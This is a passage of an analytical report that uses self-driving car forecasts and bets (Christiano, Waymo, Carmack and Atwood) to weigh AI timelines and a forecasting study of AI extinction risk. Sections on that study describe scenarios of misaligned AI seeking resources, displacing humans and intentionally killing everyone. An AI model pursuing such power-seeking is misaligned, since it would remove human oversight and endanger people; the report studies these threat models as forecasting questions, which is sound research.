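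The paradox, however, implies only the order in which AI will automate tasks, not the dates. It is compatible with AI automating research in 2027 and plumbing in 2035, or research in 2060 and plumbing in 2100. Slow progress in robotics doesn't help to choose between these timetables. Evidence for an early date has to come from progress in software.

Narayanan offers an alternative to the paradox that is more favourable to the sceptics. He thinks the important difference is between closed problems, such as chess, which have fixed rules and quick feedback, and open-ended ones, such as legal argument, where nobody can mark millions of attempts instantly and accurately. City streets and cluttered kitchens are also open-ended. If open-endedness delayed cars and robots, AI lawyers and scientists may be slow to arrive for the same reason, and the lesson from cars also applies to software.

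In his January 2026 essay, Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or scientific research was still "very much unsolved". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with his claim, because a computer can check a proof line by line. But much of programming and parts of AI research also give quick feedback. Code, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. So even if Narayanan is right, AI could acquire some of the skills most relevant to building more powerful AI well before robot butlers arrive.

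Slow progress in robotics offers some reassurance about AI risk. An AI system that had to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people would need millions of capable robot bodies, which do not exist. The five million factory robots are no substitute, because most industrial robots repeat a single task such as welding. Any danger that requires capable robot bodies cannot arise until robot hands improve, though whether a catastrophe would require such bodies is a separate question.

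The wait could also be shorter than roboticists expect. Goldberg, who estimates ten years, and Brooks, who estimates longer, presumably assume that people will do most of the research. If AI takes over much of that research before robots master manual work, as the paradox suggests, it could find learning methods that need less data or design better touch sensors. It would still have to build the hardware and test it on real objects, which takes time however fast the software improves.

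## Paul Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave a probability with his forecast and bet on it, unlike Brooks and the car executives. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the chance at 60%. By mid-2017 he had lowered it to 50–60%, and by 2018 to below 50%.

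Christiano lost this bet. The earliest service he thought might qualify was Waymo's in Phoenix in 2022, and in July 2023 he expected ten cities to take at least another couple of years. A 60% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. He was mainly testing the general idea that seven years is a long time and people are too sure that today's limitations will last. He wasn't trying to make much money, and estimated that an even-odds bet would earn him an average of 20 cents for each dollar staked.

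In July 2023 he wrote that, with more experience, he would have read the 2016 evidence as a 30–40% chance. At 35%, the same bet loses an average of 30 cents per dollar. He would have made fewer bets and asked for better odds, though he would still have been more optimistic than most people he knew. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 companies could deploy the cars and the exact date of the tenth city depended heavily on chance. People who know something didn't happen tend to think it was always unlikely, so his revised estimate may be too low. But the cars did reach a tenth city about three years after his deadline, which is consistent with his original forecast being too high but not absurd.

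### What insiders expected

Christiano disagrees with the common view that experts were wildly overoptimistic about driverless cars. Almost everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and three people who worked on the cars told him it seemed crazy. He thinks the impression of wild optimism comes from vague headlines, Elon Musk's statements and the prices investors paid for self-driving companies.

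A buyer can pay a high price for a company without being confident that it will succeed. Efrati reports in *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* that General Motors paid $581 million for Cruise in 2016. If GM expected a successful Cruise to be worth $30 billion, its later peak valuation, GM needed only about a 2% chance of success to break even, ignoring the cost of developing the cars. Two years after the purchase, someone with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology told Efrati that wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. Cruise's test cars were still having accidents, or near misses in which a person had to grab the wheel.

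Three insiders and one anonymous source are not much evidence, and Christiano was recalling conversations from years before. His bets are better evidence because people had to take the other side at the time. A sensible person wouldn't accept an even-odds bet against something they thought was more likely than not. But people would have accepted whether they thought the chance was 45% or 5%, and anyone who agreed with Christiano had no reason to bet against him.

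If he is right about the insiders, the missed dates are a good reason to distrust executives' promises but a weaker reason to distrust engineers and researchers who expect AI to advance quickly.

### Which lessons he accepts

Christiano draws two lessons from losing. The first is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic benchmark scores. He expects to see this gap throughout machine learning, but is very unsure how long it takes to close. The second, which he considers a small change, is to give more weight to sceptical starting assumptions, including the hard-to-explain doubts of people in the field. He made many other predictions about AI over the same seven years, and thinks he was too pessimistic about as often as he was too optimistic, but he did not publish a list that others could check.

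Christiano rejects the idea that driving is easy and that AI should have mastered it long before it could replace software engineers. Like Moravec, he thinks evolution made people so good at perceiving and reacting that driving could be as hard to automate as science or engineering. He points out that this view was widespread well before 2016, so he did not invent it to excuse his bets.

He also doubts that reliability will hold back AI in most jobs as much as it held back cars. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. A driver has to make many quick decisions with no chance to check them, while software engineers can think before they commit to a change and can test it. If an AI system gets 10% of its changes wrong and tests catch nine in ten of those mistakes, only about 1% of the changes that pass will be wrong. Testing would then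 have raised reliability from 90% to about 99% without improving the AI. Christiano adds that in many jobs the exceptional moments are opportunities to do something valuable, and missing one isn't a disaster.

This argument seems right for work that people can easily check before relying on it. It is less convincing for work without good tests, or for an agent whose actions take effect immediately. One reader made the related objection that once engineers overcome what everyone thought was the main obstacle, they discover many smaller ones, so AI will probably work as a supervised assistant long before it can replace a worker outright.

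Another reader suggested why software might improve faster than cars. Developers can make a language model better by making it bigger, but a car has to carry and power its own computer. By this reader's rough estimate, Tesla's chip used about two-thirds of 1% of the battery's energy, so a chip that needed a hundred times the power would use about two-thirds.

Christiano then applied the lessons to transformative AI, which he defined as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He gave it about a 30% chance by July 2033, roughly the figure he now thought he should have given for cars. But he had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI, and the insiders disagreed with him in the opposite direction. People working on cars had tended to think 30% by 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected tended to think 30% by 2033 was too low. So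 trusting insiders more, as he had learned to do from his lost bets, would raise his estimate for AI. That depends on which insiders he chose, though, because he thought the wider machine-learning community held similar views in the two cases.

### How far one miss should move anyone

Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally. An optimist gives ten cities a 60% chance and a sceptic gives them 30%. The cities do not open in time. The optimist had given that outcome a 40% chance and the sceptic had given it 70%. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic's share of the trust becomes:

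(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

If the two forecasters gave 60% and 30% again on a similar question, the blended forecast would be 41%. Before the miss it would have been 45%. The effect of a miss depends mostly on how confident the optimist was:

| Optimist's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Sceptic's share after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 56% |
| 60% | 30% | 64% |
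| 60% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 30% | 88% |
| 99% | 30% | 99% |

Anyone who took Musk's "for sure" to mean 99% should have lost nearly all trust in him as a forecaster after one miss. Christiano's miss is a much weaker reason to trust him less. It also can't show that 10% was the right forecast in 2016, because one miss is barely any evidence for 10% over 30%.

The calculation also assumes that a forecaster who is better on cars will be better by the same amount on the next question. That assumption is doubtful if the next question is about AI that works only through software, so the shift should be smaller than 64% implies.

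### Twenty promises from one wave

The table of promises that Brooks reprints seems to be much stronger evidence than one miss. Each independent miss multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Twenty independent misses would multiply them by 1.75²⁰, or about 73,000, and almost nobody could still trust the optimist after that.

But if a single obstacle decided all twenty outcomes, either every company would succeed or none would. The optimist would then have given a 40% chance to all twenty promises failing, and the sceptic 70%. Those are the same probabilities as for one promise failing, so the other nineteen failures add no evidence and the sceptic's share is again 64%.

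The truth lies between these extremes. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many independent cases a set of n equally correlated ones is worth, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty promises are worth about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about seven.

Besides facing the same technical problem, the companies used similar methods, and their executives could see which dates rivals were announcing. Opinions of those dates also changed together. In May 2019 Brooks, who had been expressing doubt about them for more than two years, observed that such doubt was becoming the common wisdom. The pandemic then disrupted the whole ride-hailing business.

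Christiano's lost bets, about a dozen of them, were also on nearly the same question, so he was wrong about one thing. Judging whether technologists are generally too optimistic requires failed and successful forecasts about many different technologies, and more promises made in 2016 about self-driving cars would not help much.

### When the tenth city opened

After Christiano described his losses, a reader asked whether he would take the same bet at even odds for July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. His median was 3.5 years for a stricter test, which required the cars to be able to serve more than half of the commutes in each city. He had originally written 2 and 2.5 years but changed both within a minute of posting, which he mentioned to indicate how stable the numbers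 were.

The 2.5 years ran out in late January 2026. Waymo was then in six metropolitan areas, most recently Miami, where it started admitting riders from a waiting list on 22 January, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026). A month later, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing the total to ten. At that point Tesla and Zoox were still testing in only a few cities, the Associated Press (2026) reported, so they did not affect the count.

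However, riders in the four new cities needed an invitation. Waymo's *Florida’s New Way to Ride* (2026) announced that anyone could hail a car in Miami and Orlando from 15 April. Waymo opened to everyone in Nashville on 25 June, after starting there with invited riders in April. Dallas followed on 4 August, when Waymo had already carried nearly 150,000 people from its interest list there. Waymo opened to everyone in Houston on 20 August and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

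Orlando complicates the count because it is among the fifty largest metropolitan areas but not the fifty largest cities. Counting only Waymo, and treating the five cities it served at the end of 2025 as already open, gives four possible dates:

| Who must be able to ride | Does Orlando count? | Tenth city reached | Years after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited riders | Yes | 24 February 2026 | 2.6 |
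| Invited riders | No | April 2026, with Nashville | 2.7 |
| Anyone | Yes | 20 August 2026, with Houston | 3.1 |
| Anyone | No | 14 October 2026 | 3.2 |

The last date fits Christiano's wording best. He specified the largest cities, and a service that makes people wait for an invitation is not really open to a member of the public. The same issue affected bets on Tesla's 2025 launch in Austin. One public betting market's terms, quoted by Fortune (2025), excluded services limited to invited testers, and its odds fell sharply on the day Tesla started giving rides.

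On that reading, the tenth city came about eight and a half months after his median. An event should happen later than a forecaster's median about half the time, so this is a respectable forecast, and he would have won the July 2028 bet with 21 months to spare. In mid-2026, Christiano wrote that all eleven cities Waymo then served were among the fifty largest, but Orlando is not. He guessed that the forecast would come true a little before the three-year mark. He also thought deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, though slower than he had expected.

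The stricter test is harder to settle. It multiplies the share of days when the cars can run by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. If bad weather stops the cars on 5% of days, the area has to contain about 53% of the endpoints. In 2023, Christiano believed that Phoenix would fail this test and that San Francisco would pass as soon as its service opened. Orlando's area covered 60 square miles when it opened to everyone, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). That probably leaves out most commutes in such a spread-out region, so ten cities have probably not passed yet. The 3.5 years end in late January 2027, and in mid-2026 Christiano still expected to meet that date slightly early.

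### Other wagers

A much older bet had stricter terms. In November 2010 the economics journalist Ryan Avent said that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) offered to bet him $500 that on her 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. A taxi would count, but a research prototype would not. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) reprinted a further condition, that nobody could help guide the car, from inside or "over the air".

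Timothy Lee has almost certainly won his bet with Avent, because the fourteen cities that Waymo served in September 2026 included neither Washington nor Philadelphia. Even if Waymo had connected the two cities, Avent would have had to argue that advice from remote staff does not count as guidance, a point that Brooks and his critics also dispute. Lee's broader forecast did less well. He doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, but Waymo was giving rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In reasoning quoted by National Review, he expected lawsuits and timid regulators to cause much of the delay, but Waymo's delay before 2020 looks mostly technical.

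A bet between the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood is still open. Carmack, who co-created the video game *Doom*, bet that Level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, bet against him because he thinks everyone underestimates the difficulty. The loser gives $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines a major city as any of the ten most populous in the US and requires the car to do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies.

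These terms could cause an argument. A taxi confined to one city is only Level 4, even if it can handle every street there in any weather. Carmack needs a car that isn't limited to a service area if the terms are read strictly, but such a taxi in Houston might be enough on a looser reading.

According to a ChatGPT summary posted in June 2025 in the forum thread *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (2025), Atwood was more likely to win, though the odds might shift if driverless services had spread to more cities and could cope with bad weather by 2027. The services have spread quickly since then, and Waymo now operates in at least six of the ten largest cities. But every Waymo is still limited to a service area, so with just over three years left, Atwood remains the favourite under the strict reading.

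## How the lesson enters estimates of extinction risk

Christiano used his lost bets to revise his estimate of the year by which AI might match human experts. Other people go further and conclude from driverless cars that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. This extra step is easy to miss because some of the writers who inspire it discuss only when powerful AI will arrive.

Brooks comes closest to openly applying the lesson to extinction risk. In the 2019 essay where he argued that AGI would come after driverless cars, he added that humanity faced more pressing dangers, including climate change and plastics in the oceans. But he did not estimate how likely AGI would be to cause a catastrophe once it existed, and his argument is compatible with any estimate.

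Brooks's own date for AGI was unusually late. He said 2200 in a survey of 18 people for a book by Martin Ford, where the average answer was about 2099, and he later wished he had said 2300. Anyone who accepts either of his dates must put the risk of extinction from AGI before 2100 close to zero, even if they expect AGI to kill everyone once it arrives.

Brooks also expected driverless cars to arrive partly because people would modify the roads for them. He considered this irrelevant to when AGI will arrive, since a car that needs special roads is not Level 5. But it may be relevant to extinction risk, because companies can also rearrange offices and laboratories to suit an AI system that is far from general, and such a system could still become powerful.

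*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also uses driving as an example of slow deployment. The paper assumes that the risks come mainly from deploying AI. Without that premise, its forecast is only about timing too.

Neither argument includes a probability of extinction. Estimates that people wrote down and then had to defend help show how much the lesson from cars lowers such a probability.

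### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants had not understood the arguments about AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether many of them had ever encountered those arguments. He thought this might be true even of the AI experts, if they were just "people who make robot arms or something".

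The institute responded with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them work together for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Because the organisers chose people for their opposing views, the gap between the groups is wider than it would be between typical superforecasters and typical experts.

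The strict definition of an existential catastrophe required either human extinction or at least a million years with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A disaster that killed 90% of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's position. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned 37 of about 250 ideas into forecasting questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

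| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of individual answers at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

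The two groups' estimates hardly converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

The forecasts of powerful AI are a problem for anyone who cites superforecasters to support the argument from cars. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work, as judged by a panel of economists. The sceptics were as confident as the concerned forecasters that it would exist by 2100. They disagreed with Brooks on the point he drew from driverless cars, but they still estimated a tiny risk of extinction.

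The sceptics also did not think the risk was small enough to ignore. One, with the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another, Blake, thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

### How much weight cars and robots carried

The sceptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but not to displace them as the dominant force until 2450. Displacement required AI to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three sceptics answered "never". The concerned group's median estimate for displacement was 22 years away.

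To find an explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues read the sceptics' written reasoning and spoke with three of them on calls. Some sceptics expected that even after AI could do more than 95% of mental work, a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also cited Moravec's paradox, because an AI system would need physical skills to gain control over physical resources.

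Some of the sceptics' other reasons had little to do with cars or robots. For example, AI might run out of useful training data. Two sceptics who took part in the calls said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. Society might also decide against using powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

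Driverless cars illustrated one reason for expecting a late takeover, but they had little visible effect on the estimate of extinction risk itself. None of the 37 forecasting questions was about them, and the sceptics' main arguments for a low risk were about other things, such as how hard it is to kill everyone and how many steps would have to go wrong.

Robots mattered more to a few participants. Ash, a sceptic, doubted that most extinction scenarios could happen without "crazy advancement in robotics". Flint, another sceptic, thought extinction would first require AI to have a major physical presence in people's lives. The concerned participants replied that an AI system could act through people or computers instead. This disagreement was about how AI could cause extinction, not when.

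One forecasting question directly tested how much robots matter. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 an AI system would assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The median sceptic gave this 5% and the median concerned participant 20%. They also said what they would estimate the risk of catastrophe to be once they knew the outcome. From these answers Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A question scores highly only if the answer is uncertain and would change the estimate.

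Flint, the sceptic with the median score, gave the robot a 75% chance of succeeding and put the risk at 1.1% whether it did or not, so learning the outcome would have had practically no value. The outcome mattered more to the concerned group, all of whom would have become more worried if a robot had built the car.

This does not prove that the sceptics considered robots irrelevant. A single demonstration counted as success, which should not impress anyone who has followed driverless cars. Flint may have been waiting for millions of dependable robots rather than one that could build a toy. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on the question. But a sceptic whose low estimate depended mainly on slow progress in robotics should still become somewhat more worried after seeing such a robot, and the median sceptic would not.

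The question on economic growth is a better test of the broader lesson about slow deployment. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which would require AI to spread very quickly. The median estimate was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Quentin, a member of the concerned group, said the delay in integrating AI into the economy was the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point.

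If the sceptics turned out to be wrong about this, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.5%. That is five times the original estimate but a fortieth of the concerned group's final 20%. The comparison is imperfect because the definition of rapid growth excluded anything produced by AI that humans did not control. Some participants therefore took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Across both groups, ten participants thought rapid growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Even so, the sceptics' belief in slow deployment seems to account for only a small part of the disagreement.

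### What a delay does to the probability

The effect of a delay can also be calculated without asking anyone. Assume that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving in each year, h, as long as it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within n years is:

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

There are 75 years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2100. If the chance of arrival is 2% each year, the chance of arrival by 2100 is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or 78%. Halving the yearly chance to 1% doubles the average wait from 50 years to 100. That is a long delay compared with driverless cars, where Christiano's tenth city took about 1.4 times as long as the period he had bet on. But the chance of arrival by 2100 falls only to 53%.

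If the danger after arrival stays the same, the risk of catastrophe falls in the same proportion:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Average wait | Chance of arrival by 2100 | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 78% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 years | 53% | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 31% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 7% | 11 |
| 0.006% | 16,000 years | 0.5% | 167 |

The last row shows the delay needed to reduce the concerned group's 20% to the sceptics' 0.12% if nothing else changed. Nobody in the study expected to wait close to 16,000 years.

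A delay has so little effect because 2100 is far away. The lesson from cars is therefore much more useful for estimating the risk over the next decade or two than over the century.

The sceptics' own forecasts lead to the same conclusion. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, each group's estimate is the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe before 2100. Dividing by the first gives the second:

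Sceptics: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%

Concerned: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%

The two groups still differ by a factor of about 170. Their disagreement is therefore almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

A sceptic could reply that this calculation uses the wrong delay. Powerful AI might exist in 2080 but remain too weak, too confined or too dependent on people to threaten humanity until long after 2100. A sceptic called James held roughly this view, and would have judged the risk quite differently for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James expected AGI to take longer than the experts thought, with further delays before it became misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and before it could kill everyone.

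The dates for displacement allow a rough check on this reply. If displacement has the same chance of happening each year from 2023, a median date of 2450 implies about a 12% chance of displacement by 2100, and a median of 2045 implies about 91%. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it has displaced humans, this difference would make the sceptics' risk roughly eight times smaller. That is a much larger effect than in the earlier calculation, but it still leaves a factor of about 20 to explain.

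This check may understate the effect of timing. A sceptic who thinks displacement needs several slow developments in a row would give it much less than a 12% chance by 2100, even with a median date of 2450. Blake's forecasts suggest that timing matters a good deal to some sceptics. Blake gave about 0.2% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but mentioned having given 4% on another platform for extinction by 2200. (It is not clear whether that figure covered causes other than AI.)

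Blake also defended the importance of timing in a recorded call with Wesley, a concerned participant. Wesley compared AI to a car whose accelerator has stuck. The driver is still steering, but the car keeps getting faster while the driver's reactions stay the same. Blake would not have been surprised by a crash, but compared predicting extinction by 2100 to predicting that the car would crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. When Wesley suggested that they mostly disagreed about how soon AI would be able to kill everyone, Blake answered that it was "a mix".

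The participants also directly estimated how a slowdown would affect the risk. If worldwide corporate investment in AI fell by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, the median sceptic's estimate would drop from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 10%. Such a collapse would probably set AI back more than any last-mile problem, yet neither group's median estimate would fall by more than a factor of two and a half.

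These "what if" forecasts are not very reliable, though. Participants twice forecast a scenario in which AI causes two deadly or costly disasters of increasing size, spending about ten minutes the first time and about an hour the second. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk after such disasters fell from 37% to 17%.

### Where timing explains more

Delay explains much more of the disagreement about less extreme disasters. The organisers asked everyone about a group of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 because of misuse, accidents or misaligned AI.

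| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(The figures in the sceptics' column add up to more than 100% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The groups mostly disagreed about when it would come. A sceptic who infers from the delays to driverless cars that disaster would come late could reasonably give answers like these, but could not describe AI as safe. The table gives less information about extinction because the organisers did not ask about it separately for the later periods.

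The answers about extinction before 2100 give another reason to doubt that timing is the main explanation there. Participants gave separate probabilities for three ways in which powerful AI might lead to extinction:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause it deliberately | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18 |
| AI causes it by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
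| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 800 |

(Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the ratios before rounding the forecasts.)

All three scenarios require powerful AI. If the sceptics' estimates were low mainly because they expected AI to develop late, all three should be lower by similar amounts. But the gap between the groups is about 45 times as wide for AI that intends to kill everyone as for people who use AI to do so. Each group had only 11 people, so the exact ratios mean little, but the pattern suggests the groups disagreed mostly about what goals AI would have.

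The sceptics' arguments fit that explanation. They thought AI could develop a huge range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. They also thought AI might be indifferent to people or pick up human values from human data. The concerned participants thought nearly any ambitious goal would give an AI system a reason to gather resources and remove anyone who might interfere. Driverless cars do little to settle this disagreement, because their makers give them narrow tasks and people don't worry that they will try to acquire power.

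Many sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's two estimates differed little. Distance, the number of people and the variety of human societies would be obstacles even to an AI system with perfect robots.

The groups also multiplied the probabilities of different things. Sceptics tended to list what must go wrong for people to die out, while concerned participants more often listed what must go right for people to survive. Gus, a sceptic, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, but the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 0.5%, so the other steps must have lowered the probability by a factor of 30. Either method can mislead when the steps are related, because if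 one safeguard fails, the others may fail as well.

The lesson from cars can lower one of Gus's factors, the chance that a sufficiently capable AI system arrives in time. Gus doubted that superintelligent AI was inevitable by 2100, because it might need new ideas about how minds work. But a sceptic who became certain that it would arrive would still have to multiply by the other factors to estimate the risk of extinction.

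### Who has to argue against history

These differences reflected a disagreement about which past cases to use. The sceptics generally started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that predictions of technological disaster have usually been wrong. Blake cited the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Driverless cars belong with the sceptics' examples, as another technology that changed the world later than people expected.

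Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought history gave the sceptics an advantage. One pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI, or a fully automated supply chain that could keep running without people. Sceptics can appeal to that record, while people who predict a catastrophe must explain why the future will be different. Another reader replied that this makes the concerned group's position harder to argue for, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader was impressed that the superforecasters had heard the arguments at length without raising their estimates even to 1% or 2%.

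That is a fair reason to give the superforecasters' views some weight, but they earned their reputation on much shorter-term forecasts. In one large competition that Rosenberg and colleagues mention, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most of the evidence for skilled forecasting covers periods of up to two years, and nobody has shown that anyone can predict technology well 77 years ahead.

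### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the superforecasters' nearer-term predictions about AI can now be checked, and the best known was too late, whereas the car executives' promises were too early. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, three years after the tournament.

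Anyone who adjusts for the industry's optimism about cars should therefore also consider adjusting for forecasters' pessimism about software. Todd's scoring of more recent forecasts supports this. The two errors do not cancel out. Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect both, with machines learning to drive later than forecast and to do mathematics earlier.

The 2023 project included an even harder mathematical question. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. AI only had to supply the key pieces of the solution. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so its AI-assisted proof in November 2026 settled the question more than three years early.

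The sceptics did better on this question than the concerned group, though both scored poorly. The sceptics' median forecast was 20%, for a Brier score of 0.64, and the concerned group's was 10%, for a score of 0.81. The sceptics were also slightly more confident that AI would write long programs without bugs by 2030 (70% versus 65%), so their low estimates of extinction risk did not come from a general habit of expecting less from AI.

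In 2023 the participants had also estimated existential risk with and without a solution to one of these problems. The sceptics' median was 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one. The concerned group's median was 20% with a solution and just under 24% without one, so a solution would not have made them more worried. An event that led many people to expect faster progress in AI would hardly have changed either group's view of extinction.

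When AI passes a milestone years ahead of forecasts, sceptics who thought it would lack dangerous goals can consistently keep a low estimate of extinction risk. A proof about prime numbers, for example, is no evidence that an AI system would seek power. Keeping a low estimate is harder to defend for sceptics like James, who relied partly on AGI being harder to build than experts thought. Someone whose estimate is low because they expect a long wait for AGI should revise it when progress comes that early.

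The expected wait has shortened since then. But even if superintelligent AI arrives in 2027, as some experts in Croxton's report thought it might, that alone would give the sceptics little reason to raise their estimate. They had already given powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and raising that to 100% would only increase their estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%.

However, an early arrival would leave more years in which something could go wrong. Suppose a sceptic had expected powerful AI in 2080, with a small and constant risk of catastrophe each year after that. Arrival in 2027 would mean 73 years of exposure before 2100 instead of 20, and the sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.12% to roughly 0.4%.

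## Do software agents meet the same last mile?

A software-only agent works through computers and networks and has no body, so glare and slippery objects cannot slow it down. It could still face a long delay if unreliability holds back AI of every kind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks each model's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people. A model has a two-hour horizon if it completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, although the model usually works several times faster. In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* measured driving and software on this scale, comparing the growth of time horizons on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, with the progress of Tesla's driving software.

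### Driving and software on one scale

For the benchmarks, METR used published scores and measured or estimated times for people to do each task. It assumed that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor whenever a task doubles in length, and chose the horizon that best fit the scores. On METR's own software tasks, the factor averages about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has even odds on a one-hour task and odds of 1 to 1.8, or about a 36% chance, on a two-hour task. METR assumed the same factor for benchmarks with only an overall published score, because that isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the factor.

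Driving isn't divided into tasks of set lengths, so METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement, when the person takes over from the software, as success at an hour-long task. The data came from a website that collects reports and app recordings from Tesla drivers. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half when t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

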